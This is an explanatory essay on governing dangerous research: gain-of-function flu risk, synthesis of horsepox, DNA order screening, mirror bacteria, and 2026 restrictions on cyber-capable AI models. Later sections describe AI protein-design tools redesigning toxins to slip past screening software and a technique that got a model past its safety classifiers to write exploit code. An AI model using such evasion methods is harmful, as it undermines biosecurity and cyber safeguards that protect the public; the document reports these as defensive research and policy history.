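In 2014, Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby used past accident rates in high-containment laboratories to estimate the danger of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus. They put the chance that the work would start a pandemic at between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory per year. Based on how many people such a pandemic might kill, they expected an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied in 2015 that his staff had vaccines, drugs and extra protective equipment, and calculated that his own work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

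Fouchier was right that average accident rates overstate the risk in an unusually careful laboratory. But he reached his figure by multiplying several small probabilities, which badly understates the risk if one mistake can defeat several precautions. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and in Beijing it spread to other people. If the estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby is right, ten laboratories working for ten years would together have a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic.

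The benefits are just as disputed. Defenders say health officials can learn from the research which wild viruses to worry about and which vaccines to prepare. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson asks for a single case in which dangerous gain-of-function research, as opposed to ordinary work on gene function, helped produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. He adds in a later essay that virologists had never predicted a pandemic virus, and that nobody predicted COVID-19. His challenge is fair on vaccines but too narrow on surveillance, because laboratories check bird flu samples for mutations that experiments have linked to spread among mammals. It is uncertain how much this helps, since the same mutation can behave differently in another strain. The policy allows work on medical countermeasures, and agencies can ask for a faster review in an emergency.

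Another objection is that the work will move abroad, perhaps to less careful laboratories. American funding rules do not bind a foreign government that pays for its own experiments. An American ban still reduces the risk of accidents, because every laboratory that stops removes its share of that risk. It helps much less against deliberate misuse, because a paper published in any country makes the method available worldwide.

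### Making a virus without a sample

The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, now officially hold the virus. For decades governments argued about whether to destroy these stocks. Both sides assumed that nobody could obtain the virus without a sample. That assumption was already doubtful in practice, because in 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

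DNA synthesis undermined the assumption that making a virus requires a sample of it. Machines can build DNA from chemicals in whatever sequence a customer specifies, so a terrorist might build a virus from its published sequence alone, according to a report by JCVI, an American genomics institute. Researchers had made poliovirus this way by 2002, but the smallpox genome is about 25 times as long.

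In 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans published *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that is not known to cause serious disease in people, and it was probably extinct in nature. The team, based at the University of Alberta, recreated it from mail-order DNA. A WIRED story transcribed on Podchaser puts the cost at $100,000 and notes the implication that someone could do the same with smallpox.

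Evans's team wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, and Evans also hoped to end the debate over whether anyone could recreate smallpox. Critics answered that good vaccines already existed and that most experts had accepted since the polio work that smallpox could be recreated. The team's work still took experienced virologists in a well-equipped laboratory, so it does not show that an amateur could repeat it.

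Guarding the two stocks of smallpox virus is still worthwhile, because stealing the virus is easier than building it. But destroying the stocks would no longer make the virus impossible to obtain, since someone could build it from synthetic DNA. The companies that sell DNA have therefore become another place where access can be restricted.

### Checking DNA orders

In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered part of the smallpox genome by mail, according to *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* in The Scientist. Companies and officials responded with voluntary rules. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, defended that approach on the grounds that regulations take too long to write and are hard to change when the technology does. The first federal guidance, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded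 DNA* (2010), was also voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the whole history as a series of reactions to events.

Screening software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, an employee checks who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for before deciding whether to fill the order. A laboratory with a good reason to study a dangerous gene can still get it. In Anderljung and Hazell's terms, screening is much better targeted than a funding ban, because most customers never notice it.

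Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes kept falling while the cost of screening orders stayed roughly fixed, because every near-match takes up an expert's time. A company that skips the checks can therefore undercut one that does them, and the customers the checks are meant to stop are the most eager to find such a company.

In 2024 the government made screening a condition of federal research money, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but the executive order of May 2025 called for revising or replacing that framework. The replacement, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, came on 5 November 2026. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the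 letters of the genetic code, with software that the standards agency NIST has tested. They must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that approved software has not cleared. Gronvall complains that older machines can keep operating as before, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back these older machines but doesn't require it. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering new genes. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worries that a plotter could split an order among suppliers so that none of them sees anything alarming.

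The largest gap, which NTI names in its paper's title, is that privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy synthetic DNA from companies that do no screening. The people most likely to have bad intentions can avoid the screening requirement by not using federal grants.

### When software rewrites the protein

Another weakness of screening by resemblance is that different sequences can produce proteins that do the same job, and AI design programs are good at finding them. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025), Bruce Wittmann and colleagues on a Microsoft-led team tested whether such sequences could get past screening. They used openly available AI programs to redesign 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins, and ran more than 70,000 of the resulting sequences through four screening programs.

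The programs recognised the natural proteins well but were unreliable on the redesigned ones, and the weakest flagged only about 23% of them. The team told the software's makers about the problem in confidence and helped them write a patch. The upgraded programs caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work like the originals.

The other 3% matters less than it may seem, since nobody made these proteins, many might not work, and a toxin does not spread from person to person as a pandemic virus does. But the repair depended on knowing which proteins the designs imitated, so it might miss something harmful that resembles nothing in nature. American officials were planning for that problem by the autumn of 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, wrote that companies were supposed to look for dangerous functions as well as familiar sequences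 from 13 October, but that the promised guidance on how to do this had not appeared. The November policy gives NIST the job of defining dangerous sequences, but NIST's duties depend on funding it may not get.

### The push for a law

Leading DNA companies are asking for regulation, whereas American software companies fought the encryption rules. Gammack, who heads one such DNA company, argues in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that voluntary screening punishes responsible firms. An open letter in June 2026 called for compulsory screening and record-keeping. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), its signatories included heads of DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

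Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741 in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to make gene-synthesis companies screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee. California legislators have considered a state version. By mid-November Congress had passed neither bill, and NTI hoped for a combined version early in the next Congress.

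A national law would not directly cover foreign suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the size of the American market could help, because foreign companies would have to adopt American rules to sell there. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. Together, these measures might bring most of the world's large suppliers under some form of screening without a treaty. They would do little about a company that sells only within a country that has no screening rules, or about a government that wants a biological weapon and can make its own DNA.

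### Warnings that spread the danger

Bostrom coined the term *information hazard* in a 2011 paper for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The bird flu papers are the usual example, but a warning can also be an information hazard. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote in a memo that al-Qaeda had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. His group then started a small programme, which achieved little.

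Warnings also give defenders a reason to act. The *Guardian*'s order of smallpox DNA exposed a gap that criminals could have used, and helped persuade companies to close that gap. If Wittmann's group had kept quiet, the screening programs would have stayed weak until someone malicious tested them. Publishing a weakness makes sense when defenders can repair it faster than attackers can exploit it. Defenders could repair the screening software that quickly, but a vaccine against a pandemic virus takes months to develop and longer to distribute.

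The July 2026 policy counts an information hazard among the harms that can make an experiment ineligible for funding, so in principle officials could refuse a project because of the knowledge it would produce. The policy does not define the term, which, if applied broadly, could cover much of the research into which viruses are dangerous. Esvelt has argued that some of that research should stop, because with a verified list of viruses able to cause pandemics, thousands of skilled people would know what to build.

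Wittmann's group published its paper but gave the sensitive data and code to IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, which decides how much each researcher may see. The advisory board of 2011 had no such compromise. The scheme works only if discoverers choose to use it, and when many people each get to decide, one approval can be enough for publication. At least two journals rejected the horsepox paper before a third published it.

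## Mirror bacteria

A mirror bacterium would be a living cell in which every molecule is the mirror image of the usual one. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, a group of 38 researchers, including some who had long hoped to make one, proposed that nobody ever should. Their proposal is the clearest attempt so far to stop a dangerous technology before it exists, whereas the bird flu and horsepox papers set off arguments about viruses that already existed.

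### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two versions that mirror each other, like left and right hands. Both have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be turned to match the other. Louis Pasteur first demonstrated this property, called chirality, in 1848. Chemical reactions outside living things usually produce a mixture of both versions, but living things mostly use only one. They build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed building blocks, and nobody knows why.

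Handedness matters because biological molecules work by fitting together. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares them to hands in gloves, noting that her left glove won't fit her right hand. People can taste left-handed glucose, for example, but their bodies cannot use it as food.

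A mirror bacterium would function much like an ordinary one, because all its parts would still fit one another. It will exist only if somebody builds it, since existing life evolves in small steps and could not reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

### Why natural defences might fail

The 38 researchers published their warning in the journal *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report on the evidence. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that bacteria regularly enter the body through small skin injuries and through the linings of the gut and lungs. This rarely harms healthy people, because their immune systems recognise the bacteria and clear them.

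The immune system relies on molecular shape to recognise bacteria. Immune cells detect molecules typical of bacteria, then cut up the invader's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which helps the body produce antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply inside the body with little to stop it, and could kill its host. Ordinary germs often need special adaptations to get past a particular host's defences, but a mirror bacterium might not, so a single strain could perhaps infect people, animals and plants.

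A mirror bacterium might also have few natural enemies in the wild. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, could not infect it. Many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume it, and most antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on it. Its one clear disadvantage would be that much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think many environments, including living bodies, contain enough of them for it to grow.

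Scientists who have assessed the risks say they cannot rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria spread through many ecosystems like an invasive species and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Mirror bacteria could stay in soil and water and keep infecting people, whereas a flu pandemic subsides as survivors become immune.

Like Thomas Austin's rabbits, mirror bacteria would be dangerous no matter who released them. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a chemical that does not exist in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard, and accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. Adamala and colleagues add that once a bacterium with the safeguard existed, someone else could remove the safeguard fairly easily. They therefore oppose making even that version, including in responsible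 laboratories under license.

They also doubt that defences would be enough. Chemists could make mirror-image antibiotics, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The technical report considers releasing mirror phages to attack the bacteria. It concludes, in a passage Hanks quotes in the online magazine The Debrief, that the phages might reduce the bacteria's numbers but would have little realistic prospect of preventing large and irreversible harm.

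### What nobody can observe

All of this is extrapolated from how mirror molecules and ordinary bacteria behave. Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the article, said in a statement quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively. The British government's scientific advisers held an expert meeting on the subject in January 2025. Many of the risks will remain unclear unless mirror life comes into being, according to the meeting's notes as described in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, a paper on detecting such organisms.

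Most of the people who signed the warning were sceptical of the danger at first, which gives their judgement some weight. The geneticist George Church told WIRED in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect people, as *Biological risk from the mirror world* recounts, but he later signed the warning. People who come to oppose their own research goals are more believable than people who condemn someone else's. Still, the signatories could all be wrong in the same way, because they reasoned from the same evidence.

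The best published reasons for doubt come from two microbiologists who support the ban. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, point out that the immune system can detect some mirror molecules. The anthrax bacterium, for instance, has an outer coat made of a right-handed amino acid, and a vaccine based on that coat produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. But the body probably could not cut up mirror proteins, which it must do for some of its most important immune responses. Imperiale and Casadevall would not want to rely on the immune responses that still worked.

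Imperiale and Casadevall also ask whether mirror microbes might already exist. By one estimate, scientists cannot grow 99% of microbes in the laboratory, and perhaps some fail to grow because they need food of the opposite handedness. If so, other living things may already cope with them, and the risk would be lower than it looks. Imperiale and Casadevall stress that they have no evidence for this. Wain-Hobson answers that biologists have read the genomes of many microbes they cannot grow and found ordinary DNA. This shows that failure to grow is not evidence of mirror chemistry, although standard methods might miss a mirror organism. Finding one in the wild would not show that a mirror copy of a fast-growing laboratory strain was safe.

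Adamala and colleagues would lift their proposed ban if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Some of that evidence could come from safe experiments, such as tests of how immune systems react to mirror molecules. But no safe experiment could show how a living mirror bacterium would fare in a forest. The ban might therefore last indefinitely even if the fear behind it is mistaken.

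### What a ban would give up

A ban on mirror bacteria is easier to defend because little would be lost even if the danger turned out to be imaginary. The size of the feared harm cannot justify a ban by itself, since it would make almost any restriction look worthwhile.

The useful products in this field are mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Enzymes do not easily break them down, so they can last longer in the body than ordinary drugs. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a National University of Singapore commentary in The Straits Times, gives the example of etelcalcetide, which consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids and treats overactive parathyroid glands in dialysis patients. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and drug makers produced all of them without a mirror cell.

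Mirror cells could produce mirror proteins, which are hard to make in large quantities. In *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, Rigouts and Becker (2026) describe hopes for more stable medicines, long-term information storage and new platforms for bioengineering, and want the debate to consider these opportunities as well as safety. The medicines and information storage seem to depend more on mirror molecules than on living mirror cells. A ban would then mainly rule out a cheaper way of making those molecules, and that loss would be modest if chemists can improve their other methods.

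Imperiale and Casadevall reach a similar conclusion with a test they first devised for gain-of-function experiments. To pass, research must address a problem that has to be solved to protect humanity from a significant threat, people with the right expertise must have weighed its benefits and risks, and it must be possible to minimise those risks. They think most mirror molecules largely pass, but that mirror organisms fail because there are safer ways to make the same proteins and maximum containment would be impractical in a factory. Experts have discussed the risks at length, but have mostly concluded that they far outweigh the benefits.

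Wain-Hobson agrees with them about mirror organisms but accuses them of inconsistency about everything else. He argues that if even the remotest chance of an existential accident must be taken seriously, they should also have opposed the bird flu experiments, yet they have long defended such work. He has a point, but he goes too far in treating the two risks as equivalent. The flu work has at least a disputed use in surveillance, and a flu virus would not threaten plants.

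### Where to draw the line

Nearly everyone in the debate would allow mirror molecules and forbid mirror cells. They disagree about the steps in between, where the same advance may help both a drug company and someone who wants to build a mirror cell.

Adamala and colleagues would prohibit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They would also stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient for a cell, and would consider monitoring sales of the mirror versions of DNA's building blocks. They want no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for other purposes, or on most research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness.

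Mirror ribosomes are harder to classify. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and natural ones cannot build proteins from right-handed amino acids. A mirror ribosome could, which might make mirror drugs much cheaper, but a mirror cell would also need one. The news agency RBC-Ukraine calls mirror ribosomes a direct step towards mirror life and suggests that the United States and China could jointly limit their development. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how well chemists can make mirror proteins without them. The Straits Times commentary reports that the chemical synthesis of large mirror proteins has become more efficient since 2024. If that continues, giving up mirror ribosomes would sacrifice little, but if it stalls, patients might lose useful drugs because of a danger that is still several steps away.

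Another dispute is about whom the line should stop. In the summer of 2025, five scholars proposed "stop and think" points, at which researchers would discuss whether the next step was acceptable before taking it. Two of the five, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the *Science* article. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a response in Issues in Science and Technology, praises this as a procedure for legitimate researchers but objects that it makes too little allowance for people who would release mirror organisms on purpose. Such people could ignore the line and continue from the point where well-meaning scientists stopped. A line just short of a living cell may be enough to prevent a well-meant mistake, but to hinder sabotage it has to be drawn earlier, where it affects more medical research.

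Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva foundation GESDA, warned at a panel reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) that public narratives can run ahead of the science. He prefers a few clear, narrow red lines to a broad framework that tries to anticipate every danger. The Singapore commentary recommends increasing scrutiny as research starts to combine the abilities that a mirror organism would require. Narrow red lines are easier to enforce, but gradually increasing scrutiny copes better with unexpected developments, though it requires someone to review the research. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that there is no established way to decide which of this research to restrict and which only to monitor.

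### From a warning to rules

Several of the authors helped set up a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion. Scientists and policy experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, in Manchester that September, and in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium.

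*Mirror Life*, a brief published in March 2026 by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". The board wants a global forum to define red lines and strengthen monitoring well before anyone can build such an organism.

None of this is binding. Some of the scientists who wrote the *Science* paper said in Think Global Health that self-restraint by scientists would not be enough and that governments needed to turn it into durable policy. The firmest step so far is the footnote on mirror organisms in the July 2026 US funding policy, which does not ban privately funded work.

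*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, explains why two familiar approaches would fail. The first, which governments often take, is to let a technology develop and write rules once they see what goes wrong. With mirror life there may be few reliable warning signs, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The second is to classify the research, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Secrecy would not stop other countries, because many have capable scientists and the materials are available worldwide. It would also lead rival governments to suspect one another of building a weapon.

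Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend openness, beginning with China. They expect that anyone who tries to create mirror life will do so because they reject the warnings, think they can control the risks, or imagine it would make a controllable weapon. Shared evidence could correct all three beliefs. It would not deter someone who wanted the catastrophe, so the strategy also includes monitoring and verification.

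Their boldest recommendation is that the United States should commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. Suspecting a rival of building nuclear weapons was a reason to build one's own, because they can deter a nuclear attack, but developing mirror bacteria would not protect a country from a rival's. Kalra and colleagues are also wary of relying on countermeasures, which they would keep as limited contingencies. Adamala and colleagues want any research on countermeasures to be done openly and internationally so that other countries can trust it.

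The two governments have not yet taken up the offer, as far as their public statements show. NTI urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to use their September 2026 summit to promote national and international safeguards against mirror life. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI among the results, but not mirror life. The White House's version, as summarised in Yeni Safak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, does not mention it either. In November the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point declaration that addresses nuclear risks but not biology, according to the newsletter Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026).

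### Why scientists agreed so readily

John Glass, a synthetic biologist who co-authored the warning, said "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Virologists have never come close to such agreement about gain-of-function research.

Much of the difference comes from what people stood to lose. The bird flu researchers already had results to publish, and software companies already had encryption to sell. No company sells a product that needs a mirror bacterium, and a scientist who gives up on making one can still work on mirror molecules or synthetic cells. Governments have little to lose either, because a mirror bacterium would threaten its owner as much as anyone else. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners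 a strategic advantage and which some people once hoped to use for digging canals and harbours.

It also helped that only a few groups could seriously attempt to make a mirror bacterium. In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars. At that price, it is possible to talk to nearly everyone who might try, and several of those most likely to try wrote the warning themselves.

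These conditions may not last. The UN's advisers expect further progress to make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would let more people attempt it. Some of that progress will come from research that the proposed ban deliberately permits. Earlier in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It has ordinary handedness and does not count as alive, but biologists learned from it how to make separate parts work together. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a powerful enough AI model could make it considerably faster to create a mirror bacterium.

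## AI models withheld from the public in 2026

Three months after Amodei warned about mirror bacteria, his company, Anthropic, let only selected organisations use its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to sell to everyone because it was so good at breaking into computers. In June the US government barred foreigners from using two later Anthropic models, and as a result both went offline for everyone.

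Anthropic feared more frequent and destructive attacks on targets such as banks, hospitals and power grids. Such attacks would be serious, but far from a threat to human survival. The events of 2026 are mainly useful as a test of how central control of an AI capability works in practice.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic expected similar models to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and wanted defenders to repair important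 software first. The restriction combined licensed access with a delay, much like Bostrom's idea of getting the vaccine before the pathogen.

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it added 150 organisations in 15 countries but declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too.

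The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to an AISI post quoted in Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

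The simulation was easier than a real attack because AISI gave the model access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research group, they argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber tests, yet the launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe. A few weeks without a known catastrophe are weak evidence, because an attacker who finds a valuable flaw has every reason to keep it secret. But if GPT-5.5 did match Mythos Preview, Anthropic's lead over its competitors on those tests lasted about two months at most.

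### What the head start achieved

In a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said its roughly 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Repairs went much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain and which much of the internet depends on. Anthropic keeps a public count of the open-source flaws it has reported. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserved the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

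| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

These counts are rough. They include flaws that other Claude models found and may omit repairs that Anthropic didn't notice. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November total is lower than October's because Anthropic found that many of its reports were duplicates. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without that check.

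By November, Claude models had found nearly 38,000 possible flaws, and people had checked only a fraction of them. As early as May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. The longer list of open flaws does not mean that software became less safe, because the flaws existed before they were reported. But volunteers clearly could not make full use of a head start of only a few months.

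*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a June post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of an unpatched flaw, since publishing them would help attackers. It publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that anyone can later check that it has not altered the details, but outsiders still have to wait to judge how serious most of the findings are.

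It is also unclear how much of the benefit required a secret model. In three weeks that spring, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which any customer could buy, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to businesses repairing their own code. If so, many open-source projects need people to write and check repairs more than they need a better model to find flaws. Anthropic's later spending partly reflects this need. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, with repairs among the priorities.

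### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that it had not yet produced and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. It released a model of this class to the public on 9 June, after doubling its safeguards staff during the previous month.

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, used smaller AI systems called classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who found a small gap in their coverage would be unlikely to reach anything dangerous. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

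At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, now required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for all customers.

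The explanation that emerged was second-hand: Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all of them, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. If that is right, the marginal risk (the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools) was close to zero in this instance.

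Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But Tech Policy Press reported that at least one security researcher who had seen the underlying work also refused to call it a "jailbreak" (a way around a model's safeguards) and described it as defensive research. The government may have had better evidence, but it did not publish any with the order.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Two days later House members from both parties asked the administration why it had acted and whether other companies should expect the same, as Duncan (2026) reported. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June.

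Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. It let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, as well as the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the version with more. This makes sense if the government trusted the screening of users more than it trusted the classifiers.

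On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

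Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on restoring access for other partners.

### When an answer counts as an export

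Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something that previously didn't require one. The department had used the same kind of letter in April 2025 to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Unlike the chips, which had to be physically moved across a border, Fable 5 had not been shipped anywhere. Users typed questions and received answers from Anthropic's computers.

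The letter cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied the regulation to foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

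The harder legal question is whether using a model amounts to exporting it. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that applying this rule to Fable users goes too far, because they never see the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Under three official opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

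The government's best argument rests on distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. But people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program with effort, yet the regulations do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Even the 1990s encryption rules applied to code that a person could take abroad, whereas Fable's users received only answers.

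Judging by the published arguments, the order looks legally weak. That made little practical difference, because Anthropic complied the same evening and the government withdrew the order a week after the lawsuit began. A company that depends on its regulator's goodwill may find negotiating quicker than waiting for a court.

### Approval for GPT-5.6 and limits on GPT-6 Astra

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners. The National reported that the government had asked for this after seeing a preview, and that OpenAI told it who the partners were. Dawn reports that OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer, while the National Law Review mentions reports that the government could approve certain customers. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards a wider release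 within weeks, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not quite what the company considered optimal.

This arrangement was formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had directed agencies to set up a framework under which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before its release and help choose trusted partners for early access. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, what would make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models, according to S&P Global (2026). His reply suggests that the scheme was not fully voluntary in practice.

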